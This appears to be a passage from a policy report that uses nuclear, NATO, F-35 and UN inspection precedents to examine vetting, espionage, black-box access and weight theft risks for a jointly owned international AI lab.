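The British government learned of the breach only in 1979. Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the MP Tam Dalyell asked Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years. She replied that a Dutch internal report examined how far officials there had understood the significance of Khan's activities, and that she could not discuss its findings. On a strict reading of the treaty, the suspicion that got Khan moved in 1975 already had to be reported. But the agency that had let him in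 also decided whether its suspicions were reasonable, and reporting them meant admitting to two partners that it had failed. A joint AI lab that left security to national agencies would give those agencies the same reason to delay reporting a suspected breach.

### What the papers were worth

How much Khan took is still unclear. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Brinkhorst said Khan seemed to have reconstructed much of the rest, since he kept asking for details he lacked. The British file confirms that after his return, Khan wrote to Urenco staff and contractors, sometimes through other people, to ask for more information.

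The government's own 1979 investigation pointed to a larger loss. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), reporting a radio programme's findings, the secret version concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, probably including a newer Dutch design, the 4-M. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, cites experts in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* who thought that parts of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge resembled the 4-M. Brinkhorst had an obvious interest in a smaller estimate, and the resemblance suggests that detailed design information reached Pakistan. The information need not have been on blueprints, because a trained metallurgist with 16 days, a writing pad and documents at home could copy out a great deal.

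The supplier list may have been as valuable as the designs. A centrifuge needs unusually strong tubes, precise bearings, vacuum pumps and inverters, and Khan knew which European firms made them. *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979), a US State Department cable on talks in The Hague, reports that Pakistani buyers asked Dutch companies in 1976 and 1977 for rotor discs, end pieces, vacuum valves and a complete centrifuge for laboratory use. Dutch officials assured the Americans that those attempts had failed. But a year later, the Dutch government told its parliament that a Dutch supplier had exported 6,500 specially hardened tubes. The US State Department's *The Khan Affair* (1980) followed up on that disclosure.

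Pakistan could not learn everything it needed from drawings and parts. A rotor at these speeds breaks apart if it is slightly out of balance, and engineers learn to prevent that largely by breaking rotors. Pakistan had its own scientists for this work, including the theoretical physicist G. D. Alam. In February 1979, Dutch officials asked whether the Pakistanis had all the technology they needed. The American official Robert Gallucci answered that their purchases suggested they did, but that he doubted they could innovate or cope with a break in foreign supplies. By most accounts, Pakistan did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb until the early or mid-1980s, most of a decade after Khan's return.

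A thief of AI research would probably face a similar but shorter delay, because a failed training experiment takes days or weeks and needs no special steel. Stolen weights would involve almost no delay, since they are closer to a finished centrifuge than to a drawing of one.

### Did the CIA protect him?

Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982, later offered another explanation for Dutch inaction. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports his claim that the Netherlands held off in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to watch Khan and learn more. He said the Americans suggested in 1975 that blocking Khan's access to Urenco would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment's chronology states as fact that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan.

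The public evidence for Lubbers's account is thin. He was speaking from memory three decades later, and the remark that Rediff (2005) quotes begins with "I think" and describes what American intelligence commonly does. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, told parliament that the interview transcript showed Lubbers offering a hypothesis, and that intelligence services did not usually deal with economics ministers. Johan Remkes, the interior minister, said the Dutch security service knew of no such request, but refused to say whether it had discussed Khan with the CIA in particular. The US State Department declined to comment, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

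The court case also leaves room for suspicion. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court quashed the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address, and the authorities closed the case in 1986. Donner said they closed it because Pakistan would never extradite him. Van Velzen replied that Khan had since visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. The criminal file has disappeared. Donner thought archivists had probably destroyed it in the 1990s under the ordinary rules without recording the destruction. Dawn reported that the judge who sentenced Khan found the loss much harder to accept.

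The Dutch had reasons for not arresting Khan in 1975 even without an American request. They had suspicions but little proof, and they could easily move him to other work. An American request is harder to dismiss as a reason for closing the case in 1986. If Lubbers was right, Dutch intelligence and the United States chose to watch Khan rather than stop him, even though he had secrets that belonged partly to Britain and West Germany. Co-owners of an AI lab would want a say in a decision like that, and an intelligence service would be very reluctant to give them one.

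### Tighter rules, then sealed machines

The partners kept the treaty's basic structure. According to Hansard (1979), the Joint Committee monitored the shared security rules more closely and required regular reports from the three national authorities. The committee had been able to demand such reports since 1970, so the main change was that they became routine.

The Dutch also had a gap in their export law. In early 1979 their officials admitted to the Americans that they could not control technology or consulting services unless the information was classified or the firm belonged to the Dutch centrifuge programme. After the Khan affair they planned to extend the controls to documents about listed nuclear items, according to Hansard. Brinkhorst said in 2006 that security at Urenco had greatly improved and that governments could now stop exports of suspicious goods even if the goods were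 not on a list, but he conceded that knowledge in people's heads was much harder to control. Vetting may have changed less, since Remkes said that a modern check for the kind of information Khan was cleared to see would normally be just a search of existing records.

When the three governments later made their centrifuges available to the United States and France, they switched to what the industry calls a black box arrangement, in which the customer gets working machines but not the knowledge of how to make them. Urenco runs a plant in New Mexico this way, and the French company Areva, now Orano, adopted the same centrifuges for its plant at Tricastin. Specialists from the manufacturer, Enrichment Technology Company, assemble and install the machines. The operator supplies uranium gas and electricity and collects the enriched product, but may not look inside a centrifuge or see its design.

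The French case is the closest to a joint lab, because Areva also bought half of the manufacturer. The four governments signed a separate treaty at Cardiff in 2005 to permit this. Its preamble, in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, refers to Areva's plan to use Urenco's process for purposes other than producing weapons-grade uranium. France thus accepted half ownership of a company whose most valuable secrets stayed with Urenco's side.

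This works partly because modern centrifuges run for many years without anyone opening them, operators can leave a broken one in place, and enriched uranium reveals very little about the equipment that produced it. The customers also had little reason to cheat, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment experts, and being caught would have put their supply of centrifuges at risk. The arrangement has therefore never been tested against a host that badly wanted the technology and was willing to seize the machines on its own soil.

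### A black box that members can check

A joint AI lab could easily copy the commercial half of Urenco's arrangement by keeping the weights to itself and selling members only the model's answers. Those answers would reveal more about the model than enriched uranium reveals about the centrifuges, because members could use them to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

Checking the model is much harder. To check whether a centrifuge plant is making bomb material, an inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in the gas leaving the machines, without learning how they work. There is no equivalent measurement for a model. A member that feared a partner had planted a hidden behaviour could try millions of questions and still miss the one input that triggers it. Its experts would have a better chance if they could study the weights, training data and training records, but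 a black box is meant to withhold these from them. Fighter-jet buyers without the source code have a similar problem.

A black box would therefore suit members that only want to use the model and are willing to trust whoever built it. Members that don't trust the builder would need a way to inspect the model without being able to copy it. The Almelo partners didn't need such a method, because all three already understood the centrifuge and used black boxes only for countries that joined later. In an AI lab whose members distrust one another, even the founders might have to accept black-box access.

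## NATO: spies inside an alliance where each state vets its own people

NATO, a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, protects its shared secrets much as Urenco's owners do. Each government vets its own people, and the other members accept the result. Several spies have gained access to NATO secrets this way, including an Estonian official who spied for Russia while running his country's office for protecting those secrets.

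### How the alliance clears people

Every NATO member has a national security authority, an office that protects NATO secrets there. Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), anyone who needs information marked NATO Confidential or higher must hold a clearance, and their own country's authority investigates them and decides whether to grant it. For Confidential and Secret material, the investigation covers the past five years and relies mostly on a questionnaire, an identity check and a search of police and security records. For the top grade, Cosmic Top Secret, investigators go back up to ten years, check the person's finances and interview people who know them. A clearance lasts up to ten years, or up to seven for the top grade.

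When someone takes a post at NATO, the home authority confirms the clearance on a short form, which gives the level and expiry date but not the findings behind the decision. Britain gave the Americans a similar assurance about Klaus Fuchs. If a NATO office later has doubts about an employee, it reports them to the home authority, which alone decides whether the person stays cleared. When a clearance comes up for renewal, the host country and other members where the employee has lived may search their records, but only if the home authority asks. The employing office can still withhold documents that an employee's work doesn't require.

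The NATO Office of Security inspects how members protect the alliance's secrets. Members also keep some control over the documents they contribute, under a principle called originator control. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II* requires the originator's prior written consent before anyone releases a member's national material into the NATO system. The rule lets a government decide which documents its allies receive, but it can't stop a cleared reader from photographing them.

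### Rainer Rupp at headquarters

In 1967, Rainer Rupp, a 22-year-old West German student active in radical politics, was 50 pfennigs short for a bowl of goulash. The man at the next table, who helped him out, was a recruiter for the Stasi, East Germany's security agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994), Rupp had worked for the Stasi for eight years when he joined the economics unit at NATO's Brussels headquarters with a West German clearance.

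Between 1977 and 1989 he checked out 1,737 documents, photographed them at home and often left the microfilm in beer cans at agreed spots. He averaged fewer than three documents a week, which would hardly stand out in an office that handled classified paper every day. The documents included plans for using nuclear weapons, lists of troop strengths and descriptions of NATO's alarm systems, and the Stasi passed them on to the Soviet KGB. The presiding judge at his trial thought the information would have been "decisive" in a war.

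There was no war, so nobody can test the judge's opinion. Eastern leaders may not even have understood what their spies sent them. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* describes how Stasi agents obtained essentially defensive NATO plans, which East German and Soviet leaders took as cover for a coming first strike.

West German vetting never exposed Rupp, and he might well have stayed undetected until retirement if East Germany had survived. Investigators learned in 1990, from the files of the collapsed state, that a major spy had used the code name Topaz, but Stasi officers had destroyed or hidden the papers that identified him. More files surfaced in 1993, reportedly through the CIA, and police arrested him that July. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

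### Herman Simm, who issued the clearances

Herman Simm had been a police colonel in Soviet Estonia and a KGB informant. After independence he rose to head the national police, then lost the job in 1995. That summer he began working for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. He claimed that a former KGB officer had blackmailed him in Tunisia. The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* rejects this and attributes his treason to resentment, money and a wish for recognition.

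Simm joined Estonia's defence ministry in August 1995 and received his first clearance that November. The Security Police had ten days to check him and no surviving list of the KGB's local informants, and they had to justify any refusal on grounds that could hold up in court. They later explained that Simm had not yet been recruited when they vetted him. This is hard to reconcile with their own dates, which put the start of his spying in the summer and his clearance on 29 November. Later checks also found nothing.

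From 1996 Simm ran the ministry's offices for protecting state secrets. NATO experts examined Estonia's system before the country joined in 2004 and found that it met the alliance's requirements. Such an inspection can show whether a country has proper rules, safes and registers, but it is unlikely to reveal that the official in charge of them is spying for Russia. From June 2004 to November 2006 Simm was Estonia's national security authority. He managed the exchange of secret documents with NATO and the European Union, and issued the certificates that let other Estonian officials read them.

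Investigators proved that Simm had collected for the SVR at least 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets and at least 362 classified documents that other states or international organizations had entrusted to Estonia. He also collected at least 2,908 documents for internal use. *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010) describes a 2006 NATO counterespionage conference in the Dutch town of Brunssum, where attendees received a disc with the names of all known and suspected Russian spies in the alliance. Simm gave the disc to his handler and received a bonus of €5,000.

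The reason Western services began to suspect Simm is not public. Estonia opened a criminal case in May 2008, with help from German intelligence and the FBI, and police arrested him on 19 September. In February 2009, under a plea bargain, a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay about €1.3 million in damages. In December 2019 a court found him eligible for parole (Associated Press, 2019).

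Estimates of the damage differ. NATO's classified report, which Schmid and Ulrich obtained, ranked Simm as the most damaging spy in the alliance's history, though German prosecutors had already called Rupp's case the worst. In *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*, Lobjakas (2009) quotes the head of the Estonian Security Police, who called the damage "fragmentary" and said that no system would need rebuilding from scratch. His agency had vetted Simm, so it had some interest in a low estimate. But Lobjakas also gives a good reason to think the losses were limited. The United States, Britain, France and Germany already filtered what they gave the alliance, so few of their best secrets would have reached Tallinn.

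### How the spies came to light

Georges Pâques, a French official in NATO's press service, had worked for Soviet intelligence for almost twenty years before his arrest. Renée Kranick, who worked in the information department of NATO's secretariat, also in Paris, spied for East Germany with her husband Peter. According to a study published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, West German counterintelligence broke the East German radio code and alerted the French. French officers watched the couple and waited for military secrets to leak, but none did, and the defence lawyers thought the evidence showed only political reporting. Frederico Carvalhão Gil, an officer in Portugal's domestic intelligence service, went to Rome to sell NATO documents to a Russian officer, and Italian police arrested them both.

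| Spy | Period of spying | What exposed the spy | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Pâques | 1940s to 1963 | A Soviet defector | Life, later reduced |
| Renée and Peter Kranick | At NATO, 1962 to 1965 | A broken East German code | 12 and 20 years |
| Rainer Rupp | At NATO, 1977 to 1989 | Captured Stasi files | 12 years |
| Herman Simm | 1995 to 2008 | Not public | 12½ years |
| Frederico Carvalhão Gil | Unclear, to 2016 | Surveillance | More than 7 years |

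As far as has been disclosed, no clearance renewal exposed any of them. Vetting may still have kept many other spies out, but refusals rarely become public. Those who were exposed were usually caught through a source inside the other side's intelligence service, or through its codes and files, often with help from another country. A joint AI lab might benefit from such help, because more governments would be looking for spies working for outside states, but it would benefit much less when the spy works for one of those governments.

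### More than a weakest link

Vetting has failed repeatedly in long-standing NATO members with large security services. West Germany cleared Rupp, and Pâques was a senior French official. Simm's case seems to support the common claim that an alliance's vetting is only as good as its weakest national authority, and Schmid and Ulrich treat it as a sign of the risk NATO took by expanding eastward. But they also mention a French officer who gave NATO's bombing plans to Yugoslavia and a British general's interpreter who spied for Iran.

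The saying also understates the problem, because the risks add up and make the group much less reliable than any one member. Suppose a lab has eight members, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without a spy among the people it has cleared. If the risks are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 per cent.

A member that doubts another's clearances has few options within the rules. It can report its suspicions to the person's home authority, but that authority may be protecting the suspect or, as in Estonia, may be run by the suspect. In practice, the larger allies share less, as Lobjakas describes. A government can hold back one report and release the next, but this approach would work badly for a jointly trained model, because no single originator's consent would settle who may use the weights, and there is no practical way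 to withdraw one member's contribution after training.

A central vetting office that answers to all the members could do better than national authorities only if it had their police records and intelligence files. States refuse to share these because they would reveal sources and show what a service doesn't know. The Brunssum disc suggests that states have reason to refuse. NATO members pooled the names of suspected spies so that they could catch them, and the list went to Moscow. A central office would hold many such files, and the person running it would be in a position like Simm's.

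Members might accept a narrower check, in which each searches its own records for a candidate's name and reports only whether it has a concern. NATO already does a little of this when the home authority asks, and a lab could make it compulsory. But a concern reported without evidence would be hard to challenge, and a government might use one to keep a rival's best researchers away from the model. The checks would at least cover few people, since few need direct access to the weights.

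### Vetting under the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would have a lab check people far more often than NATO does. Its five vetting tiers, called sensitivity levels, run from staff with ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custodians of the weights at level 5. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances, and at levels 4 and 5 investigators would also interview the candidate and referees. The lab would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

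If Simm had been rescreened every 13 months, he would have faced eleven rescreenings while he held his clearance. Some might have caught him, because he owned half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings, and NATO lists unexplained wealth as a warning sign. But someone outside his circle would have had to ask about it. Frequent checks would probably help more with a person like A. Q. Khan, who seems to have turned after his only check, than with a trained agent who had a cover story before the first one.

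Thiergart and colleagues fear that private vetting may prove too weak. If it does, a joint lab would have to turn to its members' governments for vetting, and it would then depend on the same national authorities that NATO does.

The draft's rules on foreign contacts, which employees must report from level 3 upward, would also need rewriting. In a joint lab, an engineer meets foreign colleagues every day, and the contact that matters most may be a call from her own defence ministry. NATO's directive treats links to hostile intelligence services as a warning sign but exempts those authorized in the course of official duty. That exemption would cover a spy's contact with the government that sent her to the lab, because that government would have authorized it.

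### Two people from two countries

Because private vetting is limited, the draft also relies on people watching one another. Two people with level 5 clearance must be present in the most secure areas at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, introduced a similar approval rule after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret files in 2013. A joint lab could also require the two people to come from different member states, so that a government with its own person in the room would not have to rely on another state's vetting.

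Suppose five states each supply four custodians, and a computer draws a pair at random for every shift. The 20 custodians can form 190 pairs, six of which consist of two people from state A. If same-state pairs are allowed, two of A's custodians will be alone in the room about once in 32 shifts. With three shifts a day, A would get this opportunity roughly every eleven days without recruiting anyone. The two-nation rule prevents this and leaves 160 possible pairs.

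If A secretly recruits one custodian from state B, four of the 160 pairs will combine that person with one of A's four custodians. A will then control the room once in 40 shifts, or about every two weeks. That one recruitment restores most of the access the rule took from A. Rotating the pairs, a standard precaution against collusion, keeps two people from becoming too familiar with each other, but a thief who needs only one night can wait until the right pair is on shift. The draft's limits on how fast data can leave would still be an obstacle.

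If A and B are close allies whose governments agree to act together, they don't need to recruit anyone, because 16 of the 160 pairs, one in ten, consist entirely of their people. Adding a third person from a third state would defeat that alliance and force A, acting alone, to recruit two foreigners from different countries. It would also require 50 per cent more people on every shift. Even then, most members would often have nobody present. Under the two-person version, any given state has a custodian in the room only 40 per cent of the time.

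Different passports don't guarantee different loyalties, either. A rule that only required pairing people of different nationalities would have accepted Rupp and his British-born wife, Ann-Christine. She was a secretary at the British military mission in Brussels when they met, and she also passed NATO documents to the Stasi until she quit in 1980.

Two honest custodians can also be vulnerable to the same pressure. All 20 might live in the host state, which could threaten their residence permits or prosecute them on a pretext. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, so two custodians cleared by different members could both have parents there. A lab could consider residence and relatives when it pairs people, but each member would have to hand over personal details about its own custodians, including the details that make them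 easiest to blackmail.

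## The F-35: partner tiers and access to source code

A lab that can't rely on its members' vetting could give some members less access. The F-35 programme has worked this way for more than two decades. The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin, and eight allied countries helped pay for its development. In return they got posts in the programme office, a chance to compete for contracts and priority over later customers in receiving aircraft, but not the source code, the human-readable text of the software that runs the jet. The dispute over that code is probably the closest precedent for a quarrel over access to model weights.

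### What the partners paid for

The United States paid about 86 per cent of the cost of the development phase, which began in 2001. Partners joined at one of three levels, according to *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), which uses the programme's original name and was written by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Israel and Singapore paid less for a looser arrangement outside the partnership.

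| Level | Country | Contribution | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | United Kingdom | $2.056 billion | 10 | Any version of the jet |
| II | Italy | $1.028 billion | 5 | Two of the three versions |
| II | Netherlands | $800 million | 3 | One version, and the older F-16 |
| III | Turkey, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway | $125–175 million each | 1 each | Work on the project itself |
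| Non-partner | Israel, Singapore | About $50 million each | None | None |

Britain's ten staff included the deputy director of the systems engineering team, and British officials helped set the aircraft's requirements. The Level III countries had no direct vote on requirements.

A higher partnership level brought more influence and wider rights to use data, but had less effect on what a partner could read. Staff from every partner country could open most of the programme's unclassified database. Some files were available only to Americans or to members of a particular engineering team, and US disclosure rules governed the release of classified material. The United States had promised its partners jets as similar to its own as those rules allowed, which put pressure on the rules. Some defence officials confirmed to GAO that the programme's goals had influenced decisions about which technology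 to release.

Partners also wanted work for their industries. Other joint weapons programmes had given each country contracts in proportion to its payment, but F-35 suppliers had to compete. Five partners complained in 2003 and 2004 about the work their companies had won, and threatened to reduce their participation or buy European fighters instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2009). Lockheed had already made side agreements with some governments about the contracts their firms could expect. Such promises affect security because a firm can't make a part without its design data. GAO wanted the Pentagon to identify contracts involving sensitive technology before awarding them, so that it wouldn't later have to choose between risking a leak and delaying the programme.

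The three levels applied only to development. For production, the partners signed a single agreement that divided costs according to the number of jets each country planned to buy.

### What "operational sovereignty" meant

In March 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told the US Congress that he would not sign the production agreement unless Britain could modify and repair its F-35s without asking Washington. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that an Australian admiral made a similar demand at the same hearing. The Washington Times (2006) described the underlying fear that, without full access to the source code, the jets would remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning.

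Tom Burbage, Lockheed's general manager for the programme, thought the issue was more emotional than factual. He said no partner would report that its companies had struggled to do their assigned work because of the restrictions. This may have been true, but Drayson was worried about what the Royal Air Force could do with the finished jet in a war.

In May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it. The two governments were still working out the details, according to FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty*. In July their officials signed a statement of principles, with classified annexes on specific technologies to follow (Defense Industry Daily, *F-35 JSF Program*, 2009). FlightGlobal reported that a House of Commons committee wanted the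 ministry to put most of its effort into a "Plan B" aircraft if the assurances had not arrived by the end of the year. Drayson signed on 12 December, saying he had received the assurances.

In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no other country would get the source code. "That includes everybody," he said. The refusal applied equally to Britain and Denmark, although Britain had paid about sixteen times as much. Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed for the time being and was confident of getting the rest.

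Moore, Young and colleagues (2010), in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, wrote that the United States had reopened a dispute settled in 2006. They thought other countries would ask what to expect if Washington treated its closest ally this way. But the public statements of 2006 do not clearly support the charge of a broken promise. Bush and Blair had listed things Britain would be able to do, without mentioning the code, and Schreiber maintained that partners could upgrade their jets without it. The annexes are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they promised more. The British ministry defined operational sovereignty as control over "essential aspects" of the aircraft, according to The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*, which leaves open which aspects are essential. Truman's promise to Attlee of "full and effective cooperation" was similarly open to dispute.

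By 2009 Britain also had less leverage, because it had signed the production agreement, committed $2 billion to development and planned its new aircraft carriers around the jet. Members of a joint AI lab would do better to agree on access before they pay, in a contract that lists the files covered: the weights, the training code, the data and the test records.

### Laboratories on an American base

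Instead of the code, partners got laboratories where they could program some of the data the jet uses. Before a flight, the F-35 loads mission data files, which describe the terrain, enemy radars and missiles, friendly forces and civilian aircraft in a region. The jet compares the signals it picks up with these files to identify what is nearby. A country can change the files without seeing the software that reads them.

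Tortorano (2015), in *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*, describes the laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida as a compromise that also relieved an overworked American laboratory. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* states that the countries using the laboratories pay the whole cost, that US policy forbids these countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and that American citizens must perform certain functions to protect US technology.

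The staffing has created a new set of tiers that don't follow the old levels. Britain and Australia have 60 people in their laboratory alongside 30 Americans. Norway and Italy share a laboratory where 15 of their people work with 35 Americans. A third laboratory, with 40 American staff, handles the remaining countries. Australia paid as a Level III partner, but it has 20 people in the best-staffed foreign laboratory and funds it equally with Britain, according to AIN's *UK/Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). The Netherlands paid more than five times as much as Australia towards development, yet it relies on the American-staffed laboratory. A country's willingness to pay for a laboratory and post its own people to Florida seems to have mattered more than its original level.

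A joint AI lab could offer something similar by letting members adapt the model with their own data, inside a building where they can't copy the weights. But whoever runs the building may see the data. A mission file, for example, shows which radars a country can recognize, which reveals some of what its intelligence services have learned.

### Israel's separate terms

Israel was never a partner, but it paid about $50 million for programme updates, studies of how to fit Israeli systems into the jet and the chance to request its own version. It later sought the source code as part of a possible purchase of up to 75 aircraft, but the 2009 refusal applied to it too. *JSF Secrets to Stay Secret* (2009) reports that the general in charge of the programme had already ruled out foreign changes to the electronic warfare software in February 2009, a setback for the Israeli firms Elbit and Elta.

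Even so, Israel seems to have more independence than any partner. By most accounts its jets carry Israeli communications and electronic warfare equipment that works alongside the American software. infodas, a German company that sells products for protecting such data, says that only Israel may run a fully independent system for its F-35s. "Fully" is probably too strong, since the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists Israel among the countries that pay for American help with mission data. Still, Israel paid less than half as much as any partner and negotiated an exception that Britain had not obtained. Formal tiers don't prevent such bargains, so each member of a joint lab would want to know what the others had arranged privately.

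### The data flowing back

Partners also worried about the data that ALIS, a Lockheed system, sent to the United States. F-35 operators used ALIS to plan and review missions, order spare parts and guide repairs. The American military and Lockheed could learn from the data how often a country flew, what was broken and perhaps how its pilots operated. Two partners threatened to leave the programme unless it found a way to restrict this access, according to Defense News' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019).

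In August 2018 the Pentagon announced a contract worth more than $26 million for Sovereign Data Management, a control meant to let each country decide what leaves its network. The War Zone's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions* reports that the foreign partners supplied all the money. The contract went to Lockheed, the company the partners wanted to keep out. They had little alternative, because only Lockheed knew the system well enough to build the control.

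Any AI lab that runs its model centrally would have a similar problem. A defence ministry's questions to a model reveal what the ministry is working on, and the lab's operators could read them unless the system prevented it. Members would want to inspect that protection themselves, or at least hire someone other than the operator to build it.

### Expelling Turkey

Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s and was promised work worth $4.2 billion when it signed the production agreement, according to FlightGlobal. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme because it had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that operating the F-35 and S-400 together would help Russia learn to detect the jet. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020) records the expulsion.

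The United States could easily cut Turkey off from the finished product because Turkey's first jets were still on American soil, where its pilots were training. The United States kept the jets and sent the pilots home. The mission data also came from the United States, from the partner complex in Florida. Turkey was on the list of countries served when the complex opened in 2016 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Partner Support Complex Activated at Eglin*), but it is not on the current list.

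Removing Turkey from the supply chain took longer. Turkish companies made hundreds of parts, and the programme kept accepting them after the expulsion while it looked for other suppliers. Congress directed savings from elsewhere in the programme to finding new suppliers and converting Turkey's jets for the US Air Force, according to another edition of the Congressional Research Service's report. Turkish engineers kept what they had learned from making F-35 parts. Turkey flew its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, in 2024, though it is unclear how much the design draws on the F-35.

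The United States could expel Turkey from the F-35 program with tolerable consequences because it had not yet handed over the aircraft and had never handed over the source code. If the jets had been at a Turkish base, the United States would have had to ask Turkey to return them. An AI lab that hosts its model could likewise end a member's access within minutes, but it could do very little about a member that already had a copy of the weights.

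### Thefts through suppliers

Tiers did little against outsiders who broke into contractors' computers. According to press reports summarized in Tenable's *Joint Strike Fighter Plan Compromise*, spies copied terabytes of design data in 2007 and 2008 and encrypted it as they removed it, so investigators couldn't be sure what they had taken. StrategyPage's *China Has F-35 Fever* (2014) describes repeated attacks since 2008 on Danish companies and military organizations involved with the jet, with China as the main suspect. It also reports that Chinese hackers reached design files, including F-35 data, at Britain's BAE in 2009. In 2017 Australian officials disclosed that a hacker had taken F-35 data from a small Australian subcontractor. The Diplomat's *What Does the Latest F-35 Data Breach Teach Us* (2017) argues from that case that building any weapon with a partner may expose its technology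 to opponents.

Spies targeted American contractors as well as partners, but Lockheed had permission to deal with more than 200 suppliers in partner countries, and each was another network to defend. That permission excluded classified information and some sensitive data on stealth, radar and propulsion, which probably limited the damage. An AI lab needs far fewer suppliers to handle its secrets, and it could avoid much of this risk by refusing political demands to spread technical work among members.

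### The "kill switch" debate

In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and Europeans began to ask whether Washington could ground their F-35s. On 10 March the defence department of Switzerland, which had ordered the jet, said that remote control or blocking "is not possible" and that Switzerland could use the aircraft independently for its defence (quoted in Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information*). The Pentagon's programme office also denied that a kill switch existed, and Lockheed said it gave customers what they needed to maintain their jets.

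No public evidence contradicts these denials, but the Swiss could not fully check theirs. A hidden command could be anywhere in more than eight million lines of code that Switzerland can't read. Even a country that had the code would need to confirm that the software on its jets was built from that code and nothing else. British officials had the same fear in 2006, and withholding the code left it unresolved.

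Many analysts think a remote switch matters less than buyers' ordinary dependence on the United States. An expert at RUSI, a London defence think tank, pointed to many customers' reliance on mission data files (RUSI, *Will Lockheed’s F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?*, 2025). A remote switch would ground a jet at once. If Washington withheld new mission data, the jet would still fly but would become worse at recognizing new threats, and a halt in spare parts would mean fewer jets flying each month. The decline could be quick, since only a quarter of the fleet was fully mission capable in fiscal 2025 even with normal support, according to a GAO finding reported in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026). Nobody knows how long a foreign air force could manage alone, because the United States has never publicly cut off a country that already had the jets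 in service.

The argument returned in October 2026, when Ukrainian forces found that their terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, lost connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. Elon Musk said the US military decided such limits, while President Trump denied ordering them. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) and *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) both treated the episode as a warning to F-35 owners. The parallel is weaker than they suggest, because a satellite terminal needs a constant connection to its provider, while an F-35 can take off without anyone's permission. A centrally hosted AI model is much more like Starshield, because every answer passes through the host's machines. A member with its own copy of the weights would be closer to an F-35 owner, because its model would keep working but gradually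 become outdated.

### One owner from the start

The F-35's restrictions achieved what Washington mainly wanted. As far as is publicly known, no partner obtained the full source code, and the programme still attracted customers. The partners had to accept assurances they could not verify about the code and about the data leaving their bases. They could tolerate this partly because they were already American allies, and partly because they could buy a different fighter. Business AM's *F-35* (2026) reports that some countries are now choosing Sweden's Gripen out of concern for their sovereignty. Members of an AI lab that distrust one another would start with less goodwill, and they might have no good substitute if the lab's model were far ahead of other models.

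The comparison also depends on who brought the technology. The United States owned the most sensitive parts of the F-35 before the partners joined, paid for most of the program and was by far the largest buyer. It could refuse to share the code because it owned it. The United States would be in much the same position in a lab built around an existing American company. In a lab like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose for the bridge powers, no member would begin with a comparable lead or an obvious right to keep the others out. The founders would have to choose who could see everything, and most would probably refuse to join if only one of them could.

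## UN and IAEA inspectors: international bodies used by national intelligence services

If the members of a joint lab won't let any one partner see everything, they could give that access to an international staff who work for all of them. The United Nations did something similar with weapons inspectors. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, and American intelligence services used its access to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, of spying too. The evidence for this is much weaker, but Iran has still kept inspectors away from its most important sites.

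### An inspectorate on loan

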